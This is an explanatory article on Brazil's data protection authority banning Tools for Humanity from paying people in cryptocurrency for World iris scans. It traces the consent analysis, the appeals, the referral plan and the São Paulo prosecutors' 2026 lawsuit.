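# Brazil's ban on paying people for World iris scans

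## What World offered in São Paulo and what Brazilian law requires

On 24 January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, announced that the technology company Tools for Humanity must stop giving cryptocurrency or any other financial compensation to people in Brazil who had their irises scanned for a digital credential called World ID. The order took effect the next day, and Free Malaysia Today's *Brazil bans Sam Altman’s Tools for Humanity from paying for iris scans* (2025) described it as a preventive measure. It banned only the compensation, so the company could continue scanning. The ANPD issued it as an interim step before deciding whether the company had broken the law.

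### World ID and the scan

Tools for Humanity, which has offices in San Francisco and Munich, develops World, a project called Worldcoin until 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the company with Alex Blania, who runs it. World aims to let people prove online that they are human. Websites have long used CAPTCHAs for this, the small visual puzzles that visitors solve before logging in. The company wanted its World ID credential to replace them, according to Bloomberg Línea's *How Much Is Your Iris Worth?* (2024). Holders could show it to services such as Reddit, Discord or Shopify without giving a name. heise online's *World* adds the example of a video call in which the other participants want to know that a face on the screen is real and not AI-generated.

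Registration uses the iris to prevent one person from holding several World IDs, because the iris pattern differs from person to person and changes little over a lifetime. At a registration site, the applicant looks into the Orb, a chrome sphere with cameras inside. It photographs the face and eyes and turns the iris pattern into a string of numbers called the iris code. The system then compares the code with those of everyone who has registered before. If there is no match, the app on the applicant's phone shows a verified World ID. Biometric Update's *World rebukes coverage of Brazil’s ban on offering crypto for biometrics* quotes a BBC reporter who registered in 2023. The reporter stared into the lens for about ten seconds until it beeped, and a second beep followed the check that the code was new.

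The only account of what happens to the images afterwards is the company's own. According to Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026), the Orb encrypts the photographs and the code, sends them to the user's phone and deletes its own copy within seconds, and the company keeps nothing. World calls this "Personal Custody". However, a process that the company calls Anonymized Multi-Party Computation also splits the iris code into fragments. Separate organisations hold these fragments and can compare them with new codes without any of them seeing a whole code. According to a company statement in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, there are three of these organisations, and neither World nor Tools for Humanity is one of them. Rodrigo Tozzi, the company's operations manager in Brazil, told CPAD News that the fragmented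 code was the only information left in the cloud.

The statement that users alone hold their data can be true of the photographs but hardly of everything the scan produces, because a system that recognises returning visitors has to keep something derived from each visitor's iris. The company regards the fragments it keeps as anonymous. The ANPD was less convinced, and it acted partly because biometric data is difficult to delete.

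### The offer in São Paulo

The company showed World at temporary stands in Brazil in 2023. Regular scanning began in São Paulo on 13 November 2024 (ID Tech, *World ID 3.0 Comes to Brazil*), with other cities planned. Reports of the initial number of sites range from eight to "more than 10". When Bloomberg Línea's reporter visited on 27 November, the app listed ten, three in shopping malls and the rest at street addresses in districts such as Penha, Ipiranga and Bom Retiro. Malinoski (2025) counted 38 by 16 January, and reports put the number at the time of the order at 48 or 50. Arthur Sabbat, one of the ANPD's directors, later observed in *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD* (2025) that the sites clustered in outlying areas and in places that many low-income people pass through.

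Registrations grew just as fast, reaching 120,000 in less than a month, according to Tribuna de Minas. By late January the company had counted more than 400,000, or roughly 5,500 a day since the opening. Some sites registered more than 500 people a day, according to a Metrópoles report that A Gazeta do Amapá republished. World had about 7 million verified users worldwide when it opened in São Paulo.

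At the Boulevard Tatuapé mall, Bloomberg Línea's reporter watched staff help people install the app and generate the QR code that starts a scan. Each person received a digital wallet and a leaflet about the app and its privacy policy. After the scan, the wallet showed a balance in Worldcoin (WLD), the project's cryptocurrency. Users could sell their WLD in the app and transfer the proceeds to a bank account through Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. The credential carries no name, but anyone who wanted the cash had to enter a CPF, the Brazilian taxpayer number.

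World released the tokens in stages. At the launch, CriptoFácil, a cryptocurrency news site, described a grant of about 53 WLD, with 25 available within 48 hours and the rest released monthly over a year. Bloomberg Línea's reporter saw a balance of 53.85 WLD and a 29-day countdown to the release of a portion, presumably the first monthly one. By late January the grant had fallen to about 48 WLD. CriptoFácil's *Worldcoin alega desinformación tras suspensión de la recolección de iris en Brasil* gives 25 WLD at registration and a total of 48.5 WLD over a year, while the Metrópoles report says 20 of 48 tokens were available after a day or two.

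The value of the tokens in reais changed from day to day. On 27 November, 53.85 tokens were worth R$739.51, or about US$122, which implies an exchange rate of about R$6.06 to the dollar. In late January the price was about US$1.85 a token, which made 48.5 tokens worth just under US$90 and the first 25 worth about US$46. The table converts both grants into reais at the same exchange rate throughout and compares them with the national minimum wage, which was R$1,412 a month in 2024 and R$1,518 from January 2025.

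| | First 25 WLD | Whole grant over a year | Whole grant as a share of one month's minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2024 (about R$13.73 per token) | R$343 | R$740 (53.85 WLD) | 52% |
| Late January 2025 (about R$11.21 per token) | R$280 | R$544 (48.5 WLD) | 36% |

The Brazilian press usually gave a range for what a person could receive. Mercado&Consumo's *ANPD suspende coleta de íris em troca de criptomoedas por startup* put it at R$300 to R$700, or 20% to 46% of the 2025 monthly minimum wage, and attributed the spread to the token's changing price. But for a full grant of 48.5 tokens to be worth only R$300, each token would have had to sell for about US$1, far below any price reported in those weeks. The range probably mixes two sums. The lower end is close to what people could withdraw within days of the scan, and the upper end is close to the value of the full grant at November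 prices. For someone who needed money that week, the smaller sum mattered more. In late January it was a little under a fifth of a month's minimum wage, for one visit to a shop or a mall. The remaining tokens were promised for later, at whatever price they then had, and that price could change quickly. It rose from about US$2.27 on 27 November to US$3.10 six days later.

The company denies that it paid for scans. Biometric Update's *Brazil bans TFH from offering compensation for biometric data* quotes its reply to the order, which said there was "absolutely no exchange of money or tokens" at verification. The company says a verified World ID lets people do several things, including claim a free share of WLD. That is a fair description of the sequence in the app, but a person in São Paulo who wanted the tokens had to have a scan first, and reporters who visited the sites found that many people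 had come for the money.

### What the LGPD requires of consent

Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD), which dates from August 2018, allows the processing of personal data only on certain grounds, called legal bases. Consent is one of several, and the company chose it for its iris scans.

Article 5 of *Lei nº 13.709/2018* (2018, in a copy from the electoral court TRE-PI) defines consent as a "free, informed and unambiguous" expression of will by which a person agrees to the processing of personal data for a specified purpose. Consent is free when the person chooses without undue interference from whoever wants the data. It is informed when the person knows what will happen to the data and why. It is unambiguous when the person clearly acts to agree, so silence is not enough. Blanket permission does not meet the requirement of a specified purpose, and article 8 makes generic authorisations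 void. Article 8 also requires the organisation using the data to prove that it obtained consent properly, and forbids it from processing data on the basis of defective consent.

The LGPD sets stricter rules for sensitive personal data, a category that includes health, religion, political opinion and, when linked to an identifiable person, biometrics. CriptoFácil's *Governo Federal investiga atividades da Worldcoin no Brasil* reported that the ANPD counts the iris, the retina, fingerprints and the shape of the face as biometrics. Under article 11, consent to the use of sensitive data must also be specific, for specific purposes, and set apart from other terms, so a person cannot give it by accepting a long contract in which it is one clause.

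Article 11 permits some uses without consent, for example where the data are indispensable for meeting a legal obligation, protecting someone's life, or preventing fraud when people identify themselves to an electronic system. The list is shorter than the one for ordinary data and leaves out "legitimate interest", a flexible ground that companies often use when they would rather not ask for consent. A business that collects iris scans therefore has few alternatives to consent, and the company behind World later tried to rely on fraud prevention instead.

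Consent also differs from the other grounds in that the person can withdraw it at any time. Withdrawal must be easy and free. The organisation's earlier use of the data remains lawful, but the person can ask for deletion. In *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD* (2025), Iagê Miola, another of the ANPD's directors, treated the right to withdraw as a large part of what consent gives people, since the other grounds do not necessarily include it. This right is hard to reconcile with a system designed to keep a record of every iris it has scanned.

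None of these provisions mentions money, and the LGPD neither forbids nor expressly permits paying for personal data. The ANPD therefore had to interpret the word "free" to decide whether a person who agrees in exchange for R$300 agrees freely.

### The ANPD and its interim powers

The ANPD is the federal body that applies the LGPD. It issues regulations under the law, investigates organisations that handle personal data and can fine them. It was an "authority" at the time of the World case and is now formally an "agency", with the same initials. Its inspection unit, the General Coordination of Inspection, opens investigations, demands documents, writes the technical analysis and can issue orders on its own. A company that objects to an order first asks the head of the unit to reconsider. If that fails, the case goes to the board of directors, the last level of appeal inside the ANPD. One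 director, the rapporteur, writes a reasoned vote, and the others join it or dissent, often in writing and without a meeting. The ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo nº 3/2025* (2025), the minutes of the board's first decision on World, lists four directors voting this way between 7 and 10 February 2025.

A preventive measure is an interim order that the ANPD can issue to avert serious harm while it is still investigating. Article 30 of its October 2021 inspection regulation sets the conditions. According to Sabbat's vote, the central one is a potential risk to the people whose data are at stake. Miola described the purpose as avoiding grave or hard-to-repair damage without prejudging whether the processing is lawful. The inspection unit needs only signs that a violation is likely and a reason why waiting would be dangerous, a much lower threshold than for a finding of guilt. Brazil's general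 law on administrative procedure even allows an authority to act before hearing the other side if the risk is imminent. The measure is provisional, so the ANPD can revise or lift it during the investigation and may eventually conclude that the consent was valid. It is binding while in force, and a company that disregards it risks a daily fine.

The inspection unit opened its case on World on 11 November 2024, two days before regular scanning began, although some news reports place the opening after the launch. Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority announced an investigation into Tools for Humanity* lists four subjects of the investigation: how openly the company informed people, its legal basis, its security measures, and its handling of groups such as children, although the service was for adults only. On 12 November, company representatives presented the project to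 the inspectors in a video meeting and received a formal request for information. The ANPD required documents including a record of the company's data processing and an assessment of its impact on the people concerned.

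## Why the regulator found paid consent unfree, and the company's appeal

The head of the inspection unit signed the order, Decision 3/2025, on 23 January 2025, ten weeks after the video meeting. The company received it on 24 January, the day of the public announcement, according to A Gazeta do Amapá.

### What Decision 3/2025 forbade

The main instruction, as Sabbat later restated it, was to suspend financial compensation, in WLD or any other form, for any World ID created by scanning the irises of people in Brazil. The company therefore could not comply by paying in reais or vouchers instead. The instruction also did not distinguish between people who had yet to register and the hundreds of thousands who had already registered and were still due monthly tokens.

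The ANPD also required the company to name its data protection officer on its website, according to the agency's notice, which Mercado&Consumo reprinted in full. The officer answers questions about personal data from the public and the ANPD. Naming the officer tells people who want to withdraw consent whom to write to.

Under the notice, the order took effect on 25 January. CriptoFácil's *Worldcoin alega desinformação após suspensão de coleta de íris no Brasil* adds that the company had five working days to stop paying and ten days to appeal. The two accounts are compatible if the order was in force from 25 January but gave the company until about 31 January to end the payments.

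Scanning remained lawful, and the company could still use consent as its legal basis. Miola wrote that the ANPD had found defects in how World obtained consent but had never called consent the wrong basis. The company could go on scanning once it fixed those defects. In principle, a person in São Paulo could still go to a mall and get a World ID, but without being paid.

### From payment to unfree consent

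The inspectors gave their reasons in Technical Note 4/2025, the analysis behind the order. Miriam Wimmer, a director and the rapporteur on the appeal, developed them in Vote 1/2025. Sabbat quoted long passages from both.

Wimmer began with the source of the payment, because the LGPD's test of free consent concerns interference by whoever wants the data. A newspaper article praising World might also sway someone, but the newspaper is not seeking the scan. Since the company that wanted the scan also offered the tokens, Wimmer described the payment as an intervention by the party seeking consent.

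The inspectors treated the payment as an undue intervention because, they wrote, it strongly influenced the decision to hand over biometric data. A good explanation of the product also influences people's choices, but it doesn't make their consent invalid. The inspectors added that the payment mattered more when the person was vulnerable or short of means, making their choice depend more on outside circumstances and less on their own judgement. Wimmer held that the greater the economic pressure on someone, the more a payment can compromise their decision. She saw the company's financial advantage over the people it scanned as one form of the imbalance of power between them.

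The first 25 tokens were worth about R$280 in late January. Someone with savings can weigh that sum against any worries about the scan and walk away, but someone behind on the rent may decide to take the money before any worries come up. Wimmer even wrote that people in need were "compelled" to consent, although nobody at the stands forced anyone.

She also argued that money could be the main or only reason for agreeing. In her view, people who came for the payment gave little or no thought to later risks or even to the purpose of the scan, and so lost part of their capacity to reflect on the choice. This argument depends on why people went, and much of the public evidence for that came from journalists. Mercado&Consumo cited reporting by the newspaper Estadão that many participants were socially vulnerable and agreed only for "quick" and "easy" money. It also noted that millions of people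 had watched TikTok videos by participants. Sabbat said that publicity about earning money from a scan, along with the location of the sites, had made the offer more powerful. This is reasonable evidence that money drew many people in, but it does not establish how many would have refused a scan without payment, which would matter most for judging the payment's effect.

Wimmer's reasoning can support a broad rule or a narrower one. If a payment from the company always makes consent unfree, a ban has to cover everyone. If it does so only for people under financial pressure, smaller payments or special protection for poorer applicants might be enough. The order covered everyone, which is practical for an interim measure because staff at a stand in a shopping mall can hardly assess each visitor's finances.

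Wimmer also doubted that the consent was informed. In a passage that Miola quotes, she wrote that a large share of the people scanned seemed not to know that the company was using their data to create a global digital identity. She took this as further evidence that people agreed for the money. People who do not know what a scan is for can hardly be agreeing to it because they want a digital identity, so the payment is the likely reason.

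Sabbat described a broader gap in information. People lacked information at the moment of the scan, but also about its purposes and what happened to the data later, and the company had not clearly defined the applications for which it was collecting the data. Visitors did receive a leaflet, but this did not ensure that they read it, and the company did not offer to show its websites in Brazilian Portuguese by default to people in Brazil until March.

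Ending the payment addresses this second defect, people's lack of information, only indirectly. People who come without any prospect of tokens presumably have some other reason for coming and are more likely to know what they are signing up for.

### Why the inspectors did not wait

To act in January rather than wait for a final decision at the end of the investigation, the inspectors had to show a potential risk, as article 30 of the inspection regulation requires. According to Sabbat, they said in Technical Note 4/2025 that the company might be collecting data on the basis of invalid consent, and that this was the risk. The sensitivity of the data increased the risk.

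The possible harm came from the difficulty of undoing a scan. If a company collects email addresses without valid consent, an authority can order it to delete them, which puts people more or less back where they started. The inspectors did not expect deletion to work here. The ANPD's notice, as quoted in Mercado&Consumo, called the company's processing "particularly grave" because it used sensitive data and because the biometric data could not be deleted. The notice also mentions "the irreversibility of the revocation of consent", which presumably means that withdrawing consent would not undo what had already happened.

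This part of the case depended on whether the stored fragments of the iris code are really anonymous, as the company says. The ANPD had not settled that technical question, and six months later Sabbat still listed the adequacy of the company's anonymisation among the subjects the inspectors had to examine. If the company is right, defective consent does less harm than the inspectors assumed. But the interim power exists for cases in which the facts are not yet known, and at the average pace since November, each week of waiting meant about 38,000 more scans.

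The inspectors feared that the scans could not be undone, but they allowed scanning to continue because their objection was to the consent, which they thought the payment spoiled. A scan is just as hard to undo when a person agrees to it without payment and with adequate information, but that person has chosen it. Miola defended the narrow measure as a balance between the company's freedom to do business and the fundamental right to data protection.

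The order was provisional, which was easy to overlook. The Record's *Brazil bans iris scan company co-founded by Sam Altman from paying citizens* reported that the ANPD had "determined" that the payments interfere with a person's decision, but the notice said only that payment "may" interfere. Wimmer was more forceful in her vote, concluding that consent obtained for money "cannot be qualified as free". But she was ruling on an interim measure, and Miola wrote in March that the validity of the consent already collected was still under examination.

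### The appeal of 27 January

The company first responded in a public statement, quoted by Mercado&Consumo. It said that its service complied with all Brazilian laws and that "inaccurate recent reports" and social media activity had led to false information reaching the ANPD. The company did not identify the false information in the quoted statement. It said it was confident that it could work with the ANPD so that Brazilians could continue to take part in World.

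Inaccurate reporting may have affected what the inspectors believed about people's motives or understanding, but it explains the order as a whole less well. The inspectors had heard from the company directly in November and had asked it for documents. The central fact in their reasoning was that people who had a scan could claim tokens. The company did not dispute this, but it denied that the tokens were payment for the scan.

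On Monday 27 January the company filed an administrative appeal against the order. According to Miola's later summary, it argued that its users' consent met the LGPD's requirements, including that consent be free and informed. It also argued that the ANPD had no grounds for an interim measure, because nothing threatened serious harm that would be difficult or impossible to repair. On this second argument, even if the ANPD doubted the consent, it could have completed its investigation before restricting the business.

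As a fallback, the company asked for about 45 days to stop the compensation if it had to. The appeal, as Miola quotes it, described a change to the registration process, "including the suspension of the grant of financial compensation to users in Brazil". The company wrote that it needed the time because the change was technically complex, but that it could complete it in that period without risk to its operation. The wording seems at odds with the company's public denial that it paid for scans, though a lawyer might simply have adopted the ANPD's own term. When the company proposed in March to continue the payments in another form, Miola pointed out that it had already said it could end them.

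The head of the inspection unit accepted the appeal with suspensive effect, so the order did not bind the company, which could go on giving out tokens until the board ruled. If registrations continued at their earlier average, about 77,000 people were scanned in those two weeks. Many accounts of the ban omit the suspension and give the impression that payments were illegal from 25 January onward. The suspension is hard to reconcile with the urgency that justified the order, since the same official had just found that every scan might do harm that was difficult to reverse.

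He nevertheless refused to reconsider the order and sent the case up to the board. In the accompanying analysis, Technical Note 8/2025, the ANPD's inspectors discussed changing the steps between the scan and the tokens as a possible stopgap until the company had a permanent way to end the compensation. According to Miola, the board was stricter and required the company to end the compensation, not just put more distance between the payment and the scan.

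### The board's ruling and the pause

The board decided the appeal over a weekend. ANPD's *Pauta de Circuito Deliberativo nº 3/2025* (2025), the agenda for the written vote, was signed shortly after five o'clock on Friday 7 February and gave the directors until 14 February to vote. The minutes, signed before noon on Monday 10 February, record that the three other directors all joined Wimmer in rejecting the appeal. The ANPD published the result on Tuesday. The order was then binding again, and the company had no further appeal inside the ANPD.

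The board also refused the 45 days. At the earlier pace, another 45 days of compensation would have covered nearly 250,000 people, more than half as many as the company had registered since November. BitNotícias, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the board refused because the company could stop paying without rebuilding its app, by postponing new appointments. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority issued a ruling upholding suspension of financial compensation*, the company had to stop the compensation at once, put off scans until it had a technical solution, and show within ten business days that it had complied. Its other obligations under Decision 3/2025 stayed in force.

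In practice, the ban on payment came close to a ban on scanning. The ANPD still permitted scans without compensation, but the company had said it needed weeks to separate scans from payments in its systems. Until it did, every new registration risked producing a forbidden payment, so the quickest way to comply was to stop scanning.

The company announced a pause in scanning, which it called voluntary and temporary, and kept its sites open, according to BitNotícias. The pause was voluntary in the sense that a company with a version of the app that gave out no tokens could have kept scanning, but the ruling left a company without one little choice. The company may also have expected few people to come without the tokens, in which case the pause hurt it less than it appeared to.

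The ruling had support outside the ANPD. Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that later took part in the case as an outside adviser, praised the decision in its *Nota pública* on the day the ruling became public. On 20 February, the São Paulo city councillor Janaina Paschoal (2025) cited Decision 3/2025 and the rejected appeal when she requested a council inquiry into the company.

Miola records that the head of the inspection unit had already found on 19 February, after a review of documents, that the company had carried out the measures on time. That finding covered compliance with the order and the board's ruling, but not whether the people who had accepted tokens since November had validly consented. The inspectors were still examining that question when the company wrote to the ANPD on 6 March to say it intended to start scanning again.

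## The redesigned payments, their rejection and the lawsuit that followed

In its petition of 6 March 2025, the company told the ANPD that it would resume scanning on 25 March and asked the board to declare that the preventive measure no longer served a purpose. Much of the petition repeated the January appeal, and Miola, the rapporteur this time, declined to re-examine those arguments because the company had presented no new facts. The petition also raised two new points: the company had changed how people would receive tokens, and it planned to stop relying on consent.

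### Tokens in a separate app

Miola lists four changes. The websites would open in Brazilian Portuguese by default for people in Brazil. A mini-app, a small program that runs inside World's main app, would gather information about the service and its use of personal data. Staff at the scanning sites would stop explaining the tokens or helping anyone get them. The function for claiming tokens would move out of the standard app into a second mini-app, which users would have to install themselves. This mini-app would release the tokens gradually, and only to people who used the service.

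Under this plan, staff at a mall in São Paulo would scan a visitor's irises without mentioning money. After going home, the visitor could install the second mini-app and collect tokens gradually. The company argued that these tokens rewarded people for using the app and the currency and were not directly linked to the scan.

The inspectors welcomed the first two changes as improvements in transparency but noted that they had nothing to do with payment. They rejected the other two because users would still get the money. In their view, the company had only put a "layer of distance" between the scan and the payment. Miola agreed that neither change stopped people from receiving compensation that resulted from the scan.

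The staff's silence about the tokens would probably have made little difference to people who had already heard about them from friends or on TikTok. It might even have left them less informed, since they could no longer ask the staff about the tokens they had come for. The gradual release could have mattered more, because someone who needs money this week has less reason to accept a scan if the tokens arrive slowly and depend on later use of an app. It might therefore have eased the pressure that most worried Wimmer in her vote on the appeal. Miola did not consider this, because the board had ordered the company to end the compensation and a weaker incentive was still compensation.

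### The switch from consent to fraud prevention

The company also wanted to change its legal basis from consent to the LGPD's exception for fraud prevention (article 11, II, g). The exception seems at first to fit World, whose scan is meant to prevent duplicate registrations. The change would also have removed the company's main legal problem, the objection that people who were paid had not consented freely, because the scans would no longer have depended on consent.

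The LGPD does not expressly forbid such a switch, and it lets the organisation that uses the data choose the initial legal basis. The company accepted that a change needed good reasons. It argued that the preventive measure was itself an "important change of circumstance", because the company could no longer rely on consent in a way compatible with its strategy.

Miola answered that the legal basis has to follow from the facts of the processing, which had not changed. The company would still collect the same kind of data and process it in the same way for the same purpose. The ANPD had not ruled out consent, so the company could keep it as its legal basis and drop the payment. Miola wrote that if the company's strategy was incompatible with valid consent, it had to adapt the strategy.

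Miola also noted that the company had said in its petition that it was convinced consent was the most protective legal basis for the people concerned. He concluded that, by the company's own account, switching away from consent would protect them less. People who had already registered might, for example, lose the right to withdraw their consent. The inspectors wrote that a switch without a substantive reason had the "appearance of evasion" of the ANPD's decision. Miola thought the March payment plan strengthened that impression, because the company was trying to remove the test of free consent while keeping the payments that had failed it.

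Miola decided only that World could not change its legal basis at this point. He did not examine whether fraud prevention could justify iris scans for a digital credential, because that question would arise only if the change were allowed. He said a change might be legitimate if the circumstances of the processing really changed or if the regulator found that the original choice was wrong. A company that relied on fraud prevention from its first scan would not face the objection to switching, but it would still have to show that the fraud-prevention provision covers its scans.

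### A fine of R$50,000 a day

Days before the planned restart, the inspectors recommended a new preventive measure, backed by a daily fine, that would interrupt the processing itself if the company resumed on the terms it had announced. Miola instead proposed keeping the existing ban on compensation and attaching a fine to it. The other three directors agreed with him on the afternoon of 24 March, about two hours after he signed his vote and the day before the restart was due.

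The fine was R$50,000 for each day the company scanned people in Brazil while offering compensation, even under a new legal form. It did not apply to scans without compensation. The ANPD's rules on sanctions capped the total at R$50 million per violation, which the company would reach after 1,000 days of fines, or about two years and nine months.

A Gazeta do Amapá put the value of the tokens for one scan at around R$600. At that rate, one day's fine equals about 83 payments. The company could have absorbed the fine easily if registrations had returned to their pace before the ban. At roughly 5,500 people a day, the fine would have been about R$9 per person, compared with R$600 in tokens.

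Miola based the daily fine on a benchmark of R$50,000 a day that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice had used in cases involving technology companies. He classed a breach of the order as serious, partly because it would involve sensitive data and obstruct the inspection, and rated the potential harm at the highest level. He also reserved the option of raising the fine if it proved too low. Ignoring the order could also have led to further enforcement by the ANPD.

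### Rewards for inviting friends

On 26 May the company proposed a different plan. It would keep consent as its legal basis, and people in Brazil would no longer be able to claim tokens for their own scans. Instead, they could earn tokens by referring others, through a programme the company already ran in many other countries.

According to Sabbat, the rapporteur on this request, a person who has a scan receives a World ID but no tokens. After 24 hours, the person can use a mini-app called Invites to generate a numerical code, which contains no personal data, and send it to a friend by email, by WhatsApp or offline. If the friend then has a scan and obtains a World ID, the person who sent the invitation can claim a reward in WLD.

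The inspection unit, which had issued the original order and rejected the March changes, accepted this plan. In Technical Note 43/2025, it found the new rules compatible with the preventive measure because they appeared to remove the direct link between the scan and the payment.

Sabbat disagreed. He thought the inspectors had considered only the link between a person's data and that person's own payment, and not whether the plan as a whole removed the risk to free and informed consent. Money was still central to the business model, since the person who sent an invitation would earn tokens solely because someone else had provided biometric data. He considered the plan a change in the form of the interference with consent, but not in its substance.

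Suppose that Ana has her iris scanned on Monday, sends her friend Bruno a code on Tuesday, and Bruno has his scan on Wednesday. On the inspectors' reading, neither has sold a scan, because neither received anything for their own. Ana's reward came from Bruno's decision to be scanned, which he made after she had already had her scan.

The board's reading starts with the reward the company pays Ana because Bruno had a scan. It gives her a reason to persuade him, and she could offer him half the tokens. Bruno's consent is then open to pressure from a friend who stands to receive money from the company. The payment may also have influenced Ana's own consent, because she needs a World ID to send invitations. If she knew about the programme in advance, she may have accepted the scan to earn from it. Bruno can also earn by inviting others once he has registered. Sabbat's vote develops the argument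 about the source of the money but does not spell out the one about the inviter's own consent, which seems at least as strong.

Still, Ana has a weaker incentive to be scanned than under the original offer. In January she could count on about R$280 within days of her scan, while under the referral plan she gets nothing unless she finds a willing friend. The difference depends on the size of the reward and on how easily people find others to invite. More than 400,000 people in Brazil already had a World ID, and the plan as the company described it would have let verified users invite friends, so recruitment could have started with a large group.

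The wording of the order favours the board, because it covers compensation for "any World ID", not just payments to the person scanned. Ana's reward is compensation for Bruno's World ID. The inspectors have a better case if the only aim is to protect people from being paid directly for their own data, since neither Ana nor Bruno is paid that way.

Sabbat also considered the comparison with transport and financial companies that reward customers for referrals. In those programmes, he argued, the invited friend gets a service, whereas World's plan made biometric data the object of the transaction. The company could reply that the World ID Bruno gets is a service. The strength of that reply depends on how useful the credential is to him. If he can do little with it, most of the immediate benefit goes to Ana and the company.

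To show that the law treats such data more strictly, Sabbat cited article 11, paragraph 3 of the LGPD, which lets the ANPD regulate or prohibit the communication or shared use of sensitive data for economic advantage. The provision supports his general point but is less relevant to the referral plan, because friends exchange only a code that contains no personal data. Sabbat did not claim that the ANPD had already used this power to prohibit referral rewards.

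He concluded only that the case file did not contain enough evidence that the plan removed the risks the ANPD had identified, not that the plan would make consent invalid. In effect, the company had to show that its new payments were safe before it could introduce them. That is a demanding standard, but the company was asking for clearance while an interim measure was in force.

The company had called its request a letter, said it was not seeking to lift the ban, and asked only for confirmation that the plan raised no concerns. Sabbat treated the letter as an attempt to reopen the decision, because approving the plan would have left the ban with no effect. He added that the company's repeated changes were making it harder for the inspectors to finish their main investigation. He sent the case back to them for a full analysis of the business model, including whether the company used the data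 only for its stated purposes.

Sabbat signed his vote on 18 July. Wimmer and the board's president, Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Junior, joined him on 1 August, and the refusal became public on 6 August. The company could still adopt the first half of its plan, scans without tokens, and leave out the invitations.

### The São Paulo council inquiry

While the ANPD considered the referral plan, São Paulo's city council was conducting its own inquiry, known as the CPI da Íris. A CPI is a temporary committee of elected members that can call witnesses and gather documents but cannot convict anyone. Paschoal had argued in her request that the public authorities could not ignore a foreign company that paid for residents' identification in its own currency. She wanted the council to examine the data's purpose, secrecy and storage, questions that went well beyond the ANPD's interim decision on payment.

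The inquiry began in May 2025. On 9 September the committee heard from Data Privacy Brasil and the consumer organisation Idec and extended its work by 120 days, according to the Câmara Municipal de São Paulo's *CPI da Íris*. The committee was still holding hearings in March 2026, when Correio da Manhã (2026) reported on the testimony of the company's head of public policy in Brazil and an information security specialist. The questions covered how biometric data is stored, how the system works and the project's economic model.

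The committee approved its final report on 7 April 2026. According to RedeTV!'s *MP processa gestora da World ID e Amazon* (2026), the report was 161 pages long and its main conclusion was that the business model carried high legal, social and technological risks. The report could not penalise the company, but it gave state prosecutors the basis for a lawsuit.

### The prosecutors' suit

On 21 July 2026, São Paulo state prosecutors sued Tools for Humanity and Amazon AWS Serviços Brasil, a Brazilian Amazon company. They filed a public civil action, a type of suit that protects the interests of a large group. Patrícia Leitão, the prosecutor in charge, works in the consumer protection office. She alleges defective consent but also goes beyond data protection law, alleging misleading advertising and exploitation of vulnerable consumers.

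Albuquerque (2026), in *Ministério Público processa empresas por escaneamento de íris*, reports that the prosecutors asked the court for several interim orders:

- The companies must preserve all data, records and metadata connected with the processing.
- They must hand over contracts and technical reports about storage.
- They must identify the Amazon company that hosts the data.
- They must suspend new iris scans in exchange for any payment or benefit until a court-appointed expert has examined the matter.

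The prosecutors want the final judgment to declare the practices abusive, permanently prohibit iris scanning in exchange for payment and order the irreversible deletion of the data already collected. They also seek at least R$240 million for collective moral damages, which compensate for harm to the public as a whole, and separate reparation for individual losses. Like the ANPD, they object to paid scanning but do not ask for a ban on all scanning. However, they also want a final decision on the people already scanned, which the ANPD had not reached.

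The prosecutors count more than 400,000 people scanned in the city. Divided among 400,000 people, R$240 million comes to R$600 each, close to what many of them could have received in tokens, though the prosecutors may have chosen the sum for other reasons. The sum is almost five times the most that the ANPD's daily fines could total for one violation.

The prosecutors also allege that the company continued the practice after the ANPD's order by granting benefits inside World's app. This is a serious accusation, but its significance depends on when the company granted the benefits and what they were. The company could lawfully give out tokens until 10 February 2025, while its appeal suspended the order. Monthly tokens for existing users after that date would be harder to defend. But inspectors found in February that the company had complied, so the prosecutors would need evidence of benefits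 that the inspectors had not seen or that came later.

In its reply, the company told the newspaper Estadão that it keeps no biometric databases of Brazilian citizens, according to *MP processa empresa de escaneamento de irís por práticas abusivas* (Gonçalves, 2026). It said that the fragments of the data go to academic institutions abroad and are not retained after verification. This agrees with the company's earlier descriptions if it means that the company itself retains no fragments, but if it means that nobody does, it is hard to reconcile with a system that checks for repeat registrations.

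Amazon's Brazilian company said that it had not identified any accounts belonging to the organisations under investigation, and that whichever international Amazon company had signed the contract would be responsible for any access to the data. This helps explain why the prosecutors want the court to establish which company hosts the data. In a separate statement to RedeTV!, Amazon Web Services said that its terms require customers to obey the law and that it acts quickly on reports of violations.

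The demands to preserve the data now and delete it later are compatible, because the expert would need to examine the data first. The company may be unable to pick out the Brazilian records for deletion if, as it claims, the fragments are anonymous and can't be linked to a person. Being able to pick them out would weaken that claim.

Press coverage up to 23 July 2026 does not report any ruling on the interim requests or that scanning has resumed in Brazil since it was paused in February 2025. The ANPD's case also had no public final decision as of June 2026. At that time, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Board of Directors of the National Data Protection Authority upheld order* ended with the refusal of 6 August 2025 and listed the ban as in force.

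## The arguments for and against paying people for biometric data

The ANPD, the São Paulo prosecutors and privacy advocates object to paid iris scans on several grounds, often without separating them. Money may distort a person's judgment of the risk, which research ethicists call undue inducement. The company may be exploiting people who have few other ways to get cash. People who come for the payment may never learn what the scan is for, so their consent is uninformed. Participants can't replace their irises, so they accept a lifelong risk in return for a small sum. These objections depend on different facts, and a ban on payment addresses some of them better than others.

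### What participants said

In *‘I sold my iris; now what?’*, Ferreira and do Carmo (2025) interviewed participants for the São Paulo news agency Agência Mural and changed their names. Débora, 51, who lives in the east of the city, saw the offer as a chance to start investing in cryptocurrency. Her 26-year-old son already had other digital wallets and saw nothing strange in the scan, since banks and phones recognise faces and irises too. Gisele, who went with her two daughters, had researched the project and wondered why anyone would pay for such data. She took part anyway, and said that most people "do it for the money". A woman of about 60 in Heliópolis, one of the city's largest favelas, also took part for the payment but did not know what the company did.

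The ANPD feared that people would agree to the scans without considering their purpose, as the woman in Heliópolis did. Gisele asked herself about the purpose and took the tokens anyway.

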